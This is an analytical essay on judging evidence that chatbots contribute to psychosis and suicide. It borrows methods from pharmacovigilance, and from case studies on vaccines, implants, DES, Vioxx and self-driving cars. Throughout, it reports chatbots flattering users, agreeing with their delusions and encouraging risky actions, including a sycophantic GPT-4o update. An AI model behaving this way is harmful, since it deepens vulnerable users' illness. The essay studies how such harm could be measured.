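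Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, found signs that the pause in Janssen's vaccine also affected attitudes to other vaccines. After reading about the pause, 43% of unvaccinated people said they were less willing to take the other main vaccines, almost as many as the 48% who were less willing to take Janssen's. Among people who distrusted the CDC, 64% said they were less willing to take a different vaccine, compared with 22% of those who trusted it. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and the same researchers found that hesitancy had been rising before the pause and levelled off after it.

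Kohler (2022), in a Stanford undergraduate thesis titled *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, estimated a much worse effect. By mid-June, 11 million fewer Americans had received a vaccine because of the pause, according to the thesis, which could have led to as many as 500 additional deaths from COVID-19. If this is right, the pause did far more harm than the clots it prevented would have done.

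The estimate depends on a model of how vaccination would have continued without the pause, but vaccination was likely to slow anyway. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* attributes the slowdown to a shortage of enthusiastic people left to vaccinate. Eleven million people would also have been about one in twelve unvaccinated adults, a change large enough that the surveys should have detected it.

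The best comparison comes from Europe, where 19 countries paused AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021 and nine did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) found that the share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine was about half a percentage point lower after a pause, which was not statistically significant. But the margin of error was about six points either way, so the study could have missed a loss proportional to Kohler's 11 million people, who are about 4% of American adults.

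The pause probably did little damage to vaccination overall, but nobody has ruled out that it led to more deaths than the few clotting deaths it could have prevented. The regulators could not have known the extent of this harm in advance, and it could easily have been the largest part of C.

### Guesswork and delay

If regulators could not estimate C for a vaccine, an AI developer may have little hope of estimating it for a chatbot. Critics of the threshold approach can fairly say that B and C are guesses, and that a formula makes them look more scientific than they are. Hill's own confidence that restricting a morning-sickness drug would do no great harm is one such guess.

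A developer does not need exact figures, though, if all the plausible ones lead to the same decision. In the invented example, a 15% probability justifies changing the default as long as B is more than about six times C. The developer guessed 20 times, so the change would still be justified if that guess were three times too high. If the developer thought the ratio might be anywhere from 2 to 20, the formula would not settle the decision, but the developer would know to find out whether the ratio is above about six.

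Delay is the more worrying problem. A company that can choose its response case by case can always decide that the evidence is not strong enough yet. It also loses money from a restriction, while users and their families suffer most of the harm, so it is likely to overestimate C and underestimate B. This can happen without anyone at the company being dishonest. Phillips and Goodman point out that keeping things as they are is also a decision, though it rarely feels like one to the people making it.

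Supporters of the approach reply that a company should fix its triggers in advance, before it knows which product or whose reputation is at stake. It might promise to preserve the logs within a day of any credible report of a death, and to finish investigating within the 45 business days that American hospitals get. It might also promise to change the default once outside clinicians have judged that the chatbot's replies contributed to the harm in three cases, unless a named executive publishes reasons for refusing. These numbers are invented too, and a real company would have to justify the ones it chose.

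A trigger for action that counted raw reports would go off whenever a case made the news. Mengesha and colleagues propose using trends instead, sorting AI harms by whether use is growing and whether harm per use is growing. If both are rising, they call for an urgent response, including an investigation into the causes and possibly regulation. If use is rising but harm per use is falling, they call the harm "mitigating" and recommend continued monitoring. They don't classify a harm if the plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100.

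This test would keep a company from overreacting when harm rises only because it has more users, but it is a poor trigger for a first response. It needs data from two periods, and it ignores how much harm is already occurring. By the paper's own estimates, bad replies to Americans seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm would count as "mitigating" in 2025, although there were more of them than in the year before.

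A list of triggers will not anticipate every harm, so it should set the latest point at which a company must act and leave the company free to act sooner. It should also say when the company will reconsider its response. When the Janssen vaccine was paused, a meeting of the vaccine advisers was already arranged for the next day, and the pause ended in ten days, whereas the boxed warning on varenicline stayed for more than seven years.

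## How much a few cases can prove

Any rule for matching the response to the evidence requires an estimate of how likely the harm is to be real. The three positions disagree first about how much a few reports should change that estimate. People who would act on the first severe reports think it should change a lot, while people who would wait for rates think it should barely change. Either group can be right, depending mostly on how common the harm is among people who never used the product.

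### Counting coincidences

Bégaud and colleagues (1994), in *False-Positives in Spontaneous Reporting*, worked out how many reports of a suspected reaction a regulator could receive if the drug were harmless. Some patients will fall ill by coincidence while taking it, and doctors will report some of those illnesses. The method needs the number of patients, the background rate of the illness and the proportion of cases that doctors report. With the time window written out separately, the calculation is

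expected coincidental reports = users × background rate × time window × chance of reporting.

Suppose 10 million people use a product, the harm strikes one person per million each year anyway, investigators count cases over one month, and people report one case in ten. The expected number is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/12 × 1/10 = 0.083.

The actual number of reports will vary around this by chance. If the cases are independent, it follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k reports when λ are expected is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. With λ at 0.083, a month has a 92% chance of no reports and a nearly 8% chance of exactly one. Three or more would happen by chance only about once in 11,000 months.

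Bégaud and colleagues found that in most realistic situations coincidence could account for at most one to three reports of a rare harm. Their examples were agranulocytosis, a severe loss of white blood cells, and toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. They regarded more than three reports of either as a strong warning that required investigation.

One in 11,000 is the chance of getting at least three reports if the product does not cause the harm, not the chance that the product is harmless. To estimate the latter, a developer also has to consider how plausible the harm was before the reports came in. Suppose the developer had put that chance at 1 in 1,000, and a product that did cause the harm would have a 50% chance of producing at least three reports by now. The reports are then about 5,500 times as likely if the product causes the harm as if it doesn't.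 Multiplying the earlier odds of 1 to 999 by 5,500 gives about 5.5 to 1, or an 85% chance that the harm is real. That is far above both thresholds in the invented chatbot example, 5% for changing the default and 37.5% for withdrawal.

The result depends heavily on how likely people are to report a case. If publicity led people to report every case instead of one in ten, three or more reports would occur by coincidence about once every 19 months. A company that watches for many harms will also get more false alarms. If it checked for 1,000 equally rare harms every month, it should expect about one a year.

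By the same calculation, three reports are much weaker evidence when the harm is common. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* used the three-report rule to study compulsive gambling and similar behaviour in people taking a class of drugs used for Parkinson's disease, but acknowledges that the rule was meant for much rarer events. It puts the background risk of pathological gambling at 1.1%, about 9,000 times that of toxic epidermal necrolysis.

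Psychosis falls between these extremes. The usual rate is 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Assuming the same time window and chance of reporting, three reports would be as surprising as in the first example only if the chatbot had about 37,000 users.

Suicide among ChatGPT's users is even further from the rare-event case. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September 2026, gives 1.2 billion weekly users. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide each year, or roughly 2,000 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Its users probably don't match the general population exactly, since they include few young children and live disproportionately in certain countries, but half that rate would still mean about 1,000 deaths a week.

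Few of those deaths would lead to a report about ChatGPT, and nobody knows how few. A relative would have to find the conversations, think they mattered and tell somebody. If that happened after 1 death in 1,000, coincidence alone would produce about 108 reports a year, compared with about one if it happened after 1 in 100,000. Twenty reports in a year would be unremarkable at the higher rate but overwhelming evidence of something beyond coincidence at the lower one. Without knowing the rate, the number of reported suicides is almost no evidence either way.

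### One implant, two diseases

By the early 1990s, between one and two million American women had silicone breast implants, and doctors had published reports of women who later developed connective tissue diseases such as lupus, rheumatoid arthritis and scleroderma. In January 1992 the FDA called for a moratorium on the implants.

But these diseases are not rare. Researchers in the Minnesota county that includes the Mayo Clinic followed 1,498 women without implants for about eight years on average and found such a disease in 10 of them. At that rate, about 6,700 of every million women with implants would have had one over the same period even if silicone had no effect. The researchers found the same share among women with implants, 5 of 749.

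The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) reviewed this study and 16 others, and concluded that together they did not support a link. It also listed weaknesses that critics had found in the case reports. Some reports omitted the type of implant or whether the woman had been ill before the operation. The delay between surgery and disease varied, as did the effect of removing the implants on symptoms.

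Publicity may also have affected the studies. One large study of nurses used diagnoses from before 1990, when alarming coverage of implants began, and found no increase in risk. Another surveyed female health professionals at the height of the publicity and relied on their unverified reports of illness. It found a 24% higher risk among women with implants, but only about a quarter of the women it contacted replied, and those with implants seem to have been more likely to reply.

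Later research has not fully settled whether silicone breast implants raise the risk of autoimmune or rheumatic disease. *Silicone breast implants and the risk of autoimmune/rheumatic disorders (2018)* compared 24,651 women with implants to 98,604 without, and found that those with implants had 22% higher odds of being diagnosed with such a disease. Researchers at six Dutch hospitals then studied more than 12,000 women treated for breast cancer and found no difference in risk between those with implants and the rest. According to the Netherlands Cancer Institute's *No increased risk of autoimmune or rheumatic diseases*, earlier studies that suggested a risk had compared women who had cosmetic implants with the general population, and these groups may differ in other ways.

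Some people wrongly took the case reports as evidence of a large danger. The reports also could not have revealed a small one. An increase of about a fifth would raise the number of cases from 6,700 to roughly 8,200 per million women, and no doctor could tell from a patient's history whether she was one of the extra 1,500.

Early case reports linking a rare lymphoma to breast implants turned out to be right. According to *Is breast implant-associated anaplastic large cell lymphoma a hazard*, a doctor described the first case of anaplastic large cell lymphoma beside a breast implant in 1997, and the first series, of 11 women, appeared in 2008. The FDA identified a possible link in 2011. By the end of June 2024, it had received 1,380 reports of the disease worldwide and 64 reports of deaths, according to its *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma*.

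These are small numbers for a product that millions of women have had, but the disease was unusual enough for them to matter. Most other lymphomas in the breast develop from B cells, but this one develops from T cells and typically appears as a late build-up of fluid in the breast with the implant. Among the reports that specified the implant's surface, 1,010 described a textured implant and 40 a smooth one. Only one of those 40 women was known never to have had a textured implant. How strongly these figures implicate textured implants depends on how many women have each kind, which the reports do not show.

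A delusion about a chatbot reflects what was on the patient's mind, which may have little to do with what made the patient ill. The delusion may therefore not be distinctive evidence that the chatbot caused the illness, even though nobody believed that ChatGPT was a god before it existed. The Vanderbilt search found as many patients who had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it as patients with AI psychosis.

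### What one case can show

When a harm is common, investigators have to learn what they can from the details of each case. Timing is the most obvious detail to check first, because fewer coincidences are expected in a shorter window. If a reaction begins within ten minutes of exposure, investigators can expect over 4,000 times fewer coincidences than if they had to consider a whole month. Timing is useful when a person follows a chatbot's dangerous advice straight away, but much less so for psychosis, which may develop over weeks in someone who uses a chatbot every day.

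A positive rechallenge, in which the harm returns when the exposure resumes, is stronger evidence if nothing else has changed, because a coincidence would have to happen twice. Doctors rarely re-expose patients on purpose when the harm is dangerous, but patients often do it themselves by going back to a product.

One case can be convincing if the mechanism is known. Pierre and colleagues, who treated the University of California patient, mention an earlier case of psychosis in someone who had taken sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide can cause psychosis, and a laboratory can measure it in the blood. An investigator who also had a record of the conversation could trace each step from the chatbot's reply to the patient's symptoms. This is close to the definitive anecdotes that Aronson and Hauben described.

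Investigators also have to rule out other causes, which takes information that many public accounts lack. Torous warned in the Harvard Gazette that news reports may leave out details such as a family history of schizophrenia. He and his co-authors distinguish four cases: a chatbot sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it, worsens existing symptoms, helps develop a delusion and encourages risky actions, or is merely the subject of the delusion. Torous thinks the first is very rare and very hard to prove. In his example, someone developing schizophrenia comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, but would probably develop the illness even without the chatbot.

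The University of California patient's relapse resembles a positive rechallenge, but her medication had changed and she had lost sleep on a flight before she relapsed. She also seems to have used ChatGPT for much of the three months between her hospital stays, in long conversations that included a kind of therapy, so the flight and lost sleep better explain why she relapsed when she did.

The relapse also fits the proposed mechanism poorly, because ChatGPT had done little to encourage it. Pierre and colleagues write that this supports the possibility that the chatbot's role was coincidental.

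However, chatbot use can itself cause sleep loss. Before her first breakdown, the patient spent a second sleepless night talking to ChatGPT about her brother. If the conversation kept her awake and the lack of sleep made her psychotic, then the chatbot contributed even if what it said had no effect. Torous notes that staying up all night and withdrawing from other people can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. An investigator who excludes every case with sleep loss as having "another cause" may therefore exclude some of the cases in which the chatbot did the most harm.

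### Transcripts and replays

A transcript can establish the order of events and also show how hard a user pushed the chatbot. The University of California patient told ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy" in looking for her brother, so some of its strangest replies were in a style she had asked for.

Developers can also replay a conversation many times to see whether the harmful reply was typical or a fluke, and whether an update has fixed it. *DelusionEval* (2026) similarly tests how different models respond to a user's message when given the earlier conversation, using the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots.

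Another approach is to write the user's side from scratch. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions (2026)*, researchers wrote 30 daily messages from a stressed, isolated and sleepless man who gradually becomes psychotic. They sent the same messages to fifteen models from four companies. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last message.

None of these tests can show that a different reply would have kept the user well. The script makes the man more deluded over time whatever the chatbot tells him. Even if a model persuaded him on day 5 to get some sleep and call his sister, he would be as ill on day 6 as the script specifies. A replay of a real conversation has the same limitation, because after the first different reply the real person might have written something else or closed the app.

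Simulated users are a partial solution. In *Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?* (2026), GPT-5 imitated the style of real Reddit users, so each new message could depend on the chatbot's last reply. But whether a simulated user recovers depends on how GPT-5 predicts people will behave, and there is little reason to trust its predictions about people who are losing touch with reality. *DelusionEval* reports that it was too difficult to design an experiment comparing models in live conversation with real or simulated people.

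### How often early reports turn out to be right

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, reviewed suspected reactions first reported in four leading medical journals in 1963 to see how many held up. Of the 52 first reports, five came from deliberate investigations and the other 47 were essentially anecdotes. Eighteen years later, 35 of the 47 anecdotes were clearly correct.

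That is about three in four, but the proportion depends heavily on the kind of report. Fourteen were of types in which false alarms are unlikely, such as a reaction that occurs immediately or at the site of an injection. Another 14 already had good support when they appeared, because the reaction had returned when the drug was given again, followed from what the drug was known to do, or was unique. The other 19 lacked convincing support at the time, and later evidence verified only seven of them.

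Venning called the other 12 "possible false alarms", because a lack of confirmation does not prove that a report was wrong. He recommended that agencies judge first reports by explicit criteria. These included rechallenge, a pharmacological explanation, immediate reactions and the repeated occurrence of very rare events, but not the number of reports alone.

Most reports of AI psychosis resemble the 19. The illness is not confined to one part of the body, it seldom begins immediately, it has many other causes, and the proposed mechanism is plausible but unproven. A developer who took 7 in 19, or 37%, as a rough starting estimate would be well above the 5% threshold for changing the default and just below the 37.5% threshold for withdrawal. The closeness of 37% to 37.5% is a coincidence, and the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true share is above or below the withdrawal threshold,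 because with only 19 reports it could reasonably lie anywhere from about 16% to 62%. An editor had also reviewed a doctor's letter to *The Lancet* in 1963 before it was published, while most reports that relatives submit through a web form get no such review.

Many recent signals have received no such follow-up. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* looked for later studies of 56 suspected reactions that researchers had found in reporting databases. It found none that confirmed a reaction, and one that contradicted a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage. Nobody had rigorously studied most of the other 55, so they could still be real. A developer that labels something a signal and promises to monitor it may likewise never learn whether it was real.

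### Comparing reports with other reports

When regulators have many reports but no reliable count of users, they often use *disproportionality analysis*. They calculate the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular harm, then compare it with the share for other drugs. If 5% of the reports on one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports on the others, the ratio is 5 and the drug deserves a closer look. Moore and colleagues used a version of this method when they found many reports of suicidal behaviour with varenicline.

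The comparison needs no denominator, but it can badly mislead. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) shows this using almost 40 million reports from the World Health Organization's database. The database contains 167 reports of one type of stroke with insulin, where the method predicts 114. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that listed diabetes as the reason for treatment, there were 81 such reports, where the method predicts 166.

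Publicity can create a disproportion in reports where there was none. Up to 1998 the database had one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A fraudulent paper claiming a link then received heavy news coverage, and in 1999 there were 42 reports, about 100 times the expected number. Large numbers of reports about one drug can also hide a problem with another. Statins are well known to cause a form of muscle breakdown and account for so many reports of it that the same problem with the antidepressant venlafaxine took years longer to stand out.

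AI has no comparable database. The method uses the other reports to calculate the expected number, so it needs large numbers of reports about many products and many kinds of harm, all recorded in standard terms. The Human Line Project's 185 accounts all come from people who believe that a chatbot hurt them or someone close to them, so there is no baseline for judging whether the share of delusions among them is high. Pooling complaints about every major AI system would solve part of that problem. But nearly all the publicity so far has been about psychosis and suicide, so the results for those harms would be as suspect as the reports of autism.

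### From eight patients to an answer

Researchers can sometimes get from anecdotes to good evidence without a large database. In the late 1960s, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital began seeing a rare vaginal cancer in teenagers and women in their early twenties. Before 1966, the hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), one patient's mother mentioned that she had taken diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, while pregnant, and wondered whether it was connected to the cancer.

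Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, tested her suggestion with a *case-control study*, which compares the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. They matched each of their eight patients with four healthy women born at the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed all the women's mothers about the drugs they had taken while pregnant, and about bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking, X-rays and breastfeeding.

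Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES. According to the study's abstract, none of the 32 other mothers had, while UChicago Medicine puts the number at one. The difference hardly matters, because even if eight mothers took the drug (seven patients' mothers and one other), picking eight of the 40 mothers at random would include at least seven patients' mothers only about once in 300,000 times.

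Doctors prescribed DES to women who were bleeding or had miscarried before, so the problem pregnancies, rather than the drug, might have caused the cancer. Bleeding and earlier miscarriages were more common among the patients' mothers, but DES was much more strongly linked to the cancer. Herbst and colleagues asked for more research and advised doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women. The FDA warned against that use the same year. Stopping deprived patients of little, because a randomised trial published in 1953 had already found that the drug did not prevent miscarriages.

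Starting with women who had taken DES would have been much slower. Herbst and colleagues found only one case of the cancer in the records of 675 patients treated with DES at another Boston hospital. *Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol (1989)* puts the risk at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters up to the age of 34, so researchers would have had to follow thousands of them for decades. By starting with cancer patients, Herbst and colleagues got strong evidence from only eight, though they could not work out an exposed daughter's risk.

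An equivalent study of chatbots would have to enrol people who had recently become psychotic for the first time, whether or not anyone suspected a chatbot. If researchers chose patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, as the hospital searches did, they would be sure to find a lot of chatbot use. They would match each patient with several people of the same age and sex from the same area, and ask everyone for permission to collect their chat logs from every service they used. The logs would improve on the DES study, which relied on what mothers remembered about pregnancies many years earlier.

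Chatbot use is also harder to study than DES. Exposure to DES came long before the cancer, whereas someone who is becoming psychotic may turn to a chatbot because of the illness. Clinicians would therefore need to estimate, without seeing the chat logs, when each patient's first symptoms appeared, and researchers would compare chatbot use before that date. They would also have to record sleep, drug use and family history. People who did not know which users had become ill would have to rate the conversations.

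Such a study would also need far more than eight patients, because many healthy people use chatbots too. Suppose that 5% of the comparison group had long late-night conversations with a chatbot, and that this habit tripled the odds of psychosis. With four comparison subjects for each patient, researchers would need about 100 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the habit raised the odds by only 50%, they would need about 1,000.

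To find out whether flattery makes things worse, researchers would have to compare people who voiced similar suspicions to different versions of a chatbot, since a chatbot can't agree with odd beliefs that a user doesn't have. Developers could help by supplying the date of each update and records of which version each user had. Researchers could do much of the rest without developers' help. At the usual rate of psychotic disorders, a region of 1.4 million people, like the one in Denmark, would have about 380 new patients a year, so researchers there could recruit the first 100 within a year even if nearly three quarters refused.

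## What the absence of a trend can and cannot rule out

Until someone does such a study, people who doubt that chatbots do much harm can point out that national suicide figures have hardly changed. People who would act on the first severe reports reply that a few hundred deaths would not show up in a national total. Both points are correct, and a short calculation shows roughly how large an effect could go unnoticed in the figures.

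### Two years of suicides

Ahmad and colleagues counted 48,824 suicides in the United States in 2024 and 48,789 in 2025. Two yearly totals would differ even if nothing that affects suicide had changed. If the deaths are independent, chance makes each total vary with a standard deviation of about its square root, or 221. The standard deviation of the difference between the two totals is

√(48,824 + 48,789) ≈ 312.

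Chance alone would produce a difference of more than about 610 deaths, in either direction, only one time in 20, so researchers usually treat smaller differences as possible noise.

The *statistical power* of a comparison is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose chatbots caused 300 more American suicides in 2025 than in 2024, and nothing else changed. A comparison of the two years' totals would have about a 16% chance of detecting the increase. The chance would be about 50% with 600 extra deaths, and would reach 80%, the power researchers usually aim for, with about 875.

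Other influences on suicide make detection even harder. CNN (2023) reported that the suicide rate fell for two years, then rose by 10% in the two years to 2022. Chatbots cannot explain that rise, because ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022. If such influences typically move the total by 2% a year, or about 1,000 deaths, chatbots would have to cause about 2,000 extra deaths in a year to stand out.

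A much larger effect would be hard to miss. If chatbots had raised suicides by 10% in 2025, they would have caused almost 4,900 extra deaths, and the total could have stayed flat only if something else had prevented nearly as many that year.

### Where a real effect can hide

A real effect could go unnoticed because so many suicides have other causes and because the harm may fall on a small group. Suppose 1% of Americans have long conversations with a chatbot every night. At the average rate, about 490 of them would die by suicide each year. If the chatbot doubled their risk, another 490 would die, and the national total would probably still look normal.

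Heavy use may also be concentrated among vulnerable people. Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* analysed answers from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 who filled in a screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis in July 2025. Of those who had used chatbots, 22% of people with high scores used them several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. Of the 113 people who used chatbots that often, 53 had high scores.

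This evidence is weaker than it sounds. More than a quarter of the sample had high scores, far more than will ever become psychotic, and a one-time survey cannot show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. People with high scores also weren't clearly more likely to have sessions of over half an hour, although long conversations worry clinicians most.

Benefits to some users can also offset harm to others in the total. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that 13% of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21 in a survey had asked AI for mental health advice. If chatbots led to 500 suicides a year and prevented 500, the total would not change. That would be a good argument against withdrawing the chatbots, because withdrawal would end the benefit too, but not against correcting the replies that led to the deaths, if the developer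 could do so without losing the helpful ones.

Changes unrelated to chatbots can have the same effect. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* notes that 988, a national crisis line, opened in July 2022 and had received more than 19 million calls, texts and chats by October 2025. It also notes that officials may record some suicides as accidental overdoses.

A total can stay flat while rates in different groups move sharply in opposite directions. Garnett and Zehner (2025) found in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* that the suicide rate among women aged 75 and over rose by about 11% while the rate among men of the same age fell by 7%.

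Finally, official figures arrive late. The government typically releases final figures about 11 months after the year ends. Ahmad and colleagues published their provisional count for 2025 in July 2026, more than a year after OpenAI released and reversed its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

A yearly total also dilutes the effect of a brief fault. That update was live for about a week. If it had raised American suicides by 20% for that week (an invented figure), about 190 more people would have died. Those deaths would stand out in a weekly count, which varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about 30, but they would add just 0.4% to the year's total. CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* describes emergency departments as a way to track suicidal behaviour in near real time, so they would be a better place to look for the effects of a sudden fault.

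### Heart attacks and Vioxx

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks in the United States without anyone noticing a change in the national figures. Doctors prescribed it for arthritis, and many of the patients were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one had no particular reason to suspect the drug. An estimated 80 million people took it (Walling, 2005, *Degree of Cardiovascular Risk from Use of Rofecoxib*).

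The first strong evidence came in 2000 from the VIGOR trial, in which patients on a high dose of rofecoxib had about five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Because the trial had no placebo group, the result could have meant either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and many people preferred the second explanation. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) later pooled the trials and found that by the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among some 20,700 patients, and that rofecoxib more than doubled the risk. Any protection from naproxen was too small to explain the VIGOR result.

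A trial with a placebo group settled the matter. Merck was running it to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. That is about one extra case for every 140 people who take the drug for a year. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug in September 2004.

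During the first 18 months of that trial, the two groups had these problems at similar rates, and a statistical test suggested that the risk grew over time. But there were few cases in those months, so the trial had little power to detect an early difference, and the similar rates don't show that the drug was safe during that period. Jüni and colleagues found little evidence that the risk depended on how long a trial lasted.

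Researchers also examined the records of 1.4 million members of the health-care organisation Kaiser Permanente in California who had taken painkillers of this general type. Patients taking rofecoxib had 59% higher odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death than those taking a similar drug, celecoxib. At high doses the odds were about 3.6 times as high, though only ten of the patients with heart problems had been taking a high dose.

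The Kaiser researchers estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They based this on the risks in Merck's trials. Using the lower risks found among Kaiser's own patients would nearly halve the estimate. Even the highest estimate comes to about 25,000 cases a year. The country had more than a million heart attacks and coronary deaths a year, and its death rates from heart disease had been falling for decades.

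Case reports would have been little help either, because a heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other. Only comparisons between groups revealed the harm. That is a fair argument for waiting for rates, but a flat national trend is not a substitute for those comparisons.

### Stating a bound

A flat trend puts an upper limit on the harm, as people who doubt the reports rightly insist. To find the limit, an analyst adds a margin for chance to the observed change. By Ahmad and colleagues' count, American suicides fell by 35 between 2024 and 2025. Adding a margin of about 610 to that change of −35 gives an upper limit of about 575 additional suicides.

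If nothing else that affects suicide changed, the growth of chatbot use between 2024 and 2025 added at most about 575 suicides in the United States in 2025, with 95% confidence. If other influences typically move the total by 2% a year, the limit rises to about 2,000. The later count that KFF used has nearly 250 more deaths in 2025 than in 2024, which would raise either limit by almost 300. Both limits cover only growth in use, because any harm that chatbots were already doing in 2024 is in both years' totals and cancels out.

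To include that earlier harm, an analyst could compare 2025 with 2022, when almost nobody had used ChatGPT. CNN gave a provisional count of at least 49,449 suicides for 2022, 660 more than Ahmad and colleagues counted for 2025. That fall is larger than the margin for chance, so the limit comes out slightly below zero, which would mean chatbots added no deaths. This much tighter limit depends on the implausible assumption that nothing else changed in three years. If the new crisis line and other changes prevented 1,000 suicides a year, chatbots could have added about 950.

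The limit on the average user's risk gets tighter as more people use the product. Suppose a product goes from having no users to being used by a share *s* of the population, and total deaths rise by no more than 1.2% (which is what 575 deaths amount to). If users are otherwise at average risk, the product can have raised their risk by at most

1.2% / *s*.

When a tenth of the population uses the product, the limit is 12%. It falls to about 2.3% when 52% do, which is the share of Americans who use chatbots weekly according to a survey that Mills Rodrigo cites. A developer whose product has spread this widely without a rise in deaths can therefore be fairly confident that it is not very dangerous to the average user, but much less confident about the heaviest users. If all the harm fell on 1% of the population, the same limit would allow their risk to more than double.

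### Counting by the mile

Researchers who study self-driving cars are in a much better position because they can compare the number of crashes with the miles driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes both. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, they were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that average human drivers would have had in the same areas. They were in about 180 crashes that caused any injury, 82% fewer than the more than 1,000 that human drivers would have had.

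Because three is a small count, it could easily have been eight by chance. Eight would still be 86% fewer than 58, so the conclusion would still hold.

The comparison also leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human drivers include people who were drunk or tired, so the figures do not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also has to estimate how many human crashes with injuries are never reported to the police, and it uses a national figure of 32% that may not fit every city.

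The figures also show little about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so about three would be expected over Waymo's distance. By the rule of three, even no deaths over that distance would barely be enough to show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than average.

An independent study supports the general finding, though it covers fewer miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, looked at about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. After excluding the many minor bumps that a human driver would not have reported to the police, it found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes.

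The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company, because companies do not have to report their miles and only Waymo chose to. It found 50 such crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, but without the miles driven, that could have been a good record or a terrible one. Anyone interpreting reports of harm from chatbots has the same problem.

### One injury in San Francisco

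On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and then a driverless Cruise car hit her too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023), the car stopped, then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She was critically injured.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later acknowledged that one reason was its failure to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise had meant to show officials the full video, but connection problems sometimes prevented this, and its staff never told them about the dragging. Fortune (2024), citing an outside law firm's review, reported that the staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself".

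Cruise then estimated that something similar might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to its filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Cruise stopped all driverless operations and, in November, recalled the software in 950 cars.

A single case can add information to good crash rates, but one crash is weak evidence of how often a fault will cause harm, which is why that estimate's range is so wide. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in its cities have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 5 million miles. Cruise's fault alone might therefore have added such crashes at anywhere from a twentieth to half of the human rate.

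But the crash showed that after hitting someone, the car could try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Engineers could not have learned this from a crash rate. They could fix the fault with a software update, so it was worth fixing even if Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers overall. The overall rate matters more for deciding whether the cars should be on the road at all.

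A chatbot transcript can likewise reveal a specific reply to correct, whatever the overall rates are.

Regulators suspended Cruise partly because of how it had described the crash. Crash rates depend on companies reporting their own crashes, so a regulator that cannot rely on a company's account of one injury has less reason to trust the company's statistics. An AI developer that wants people to accept its usage data as evidence of safety also has reason to be open about individual cases.

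### Studies that could detect an effect of chatbots

No comparable statistics exist for chatbots and mental illness. Mills Rodrigo reports that by June 2026 the Human Line Project had collected almost 450 stories, and researchers had analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people who had become delusional. With more logs like these, researchers could learn how such conversations develop, but not how often they lead to illness or what would have happened without the chatbot.

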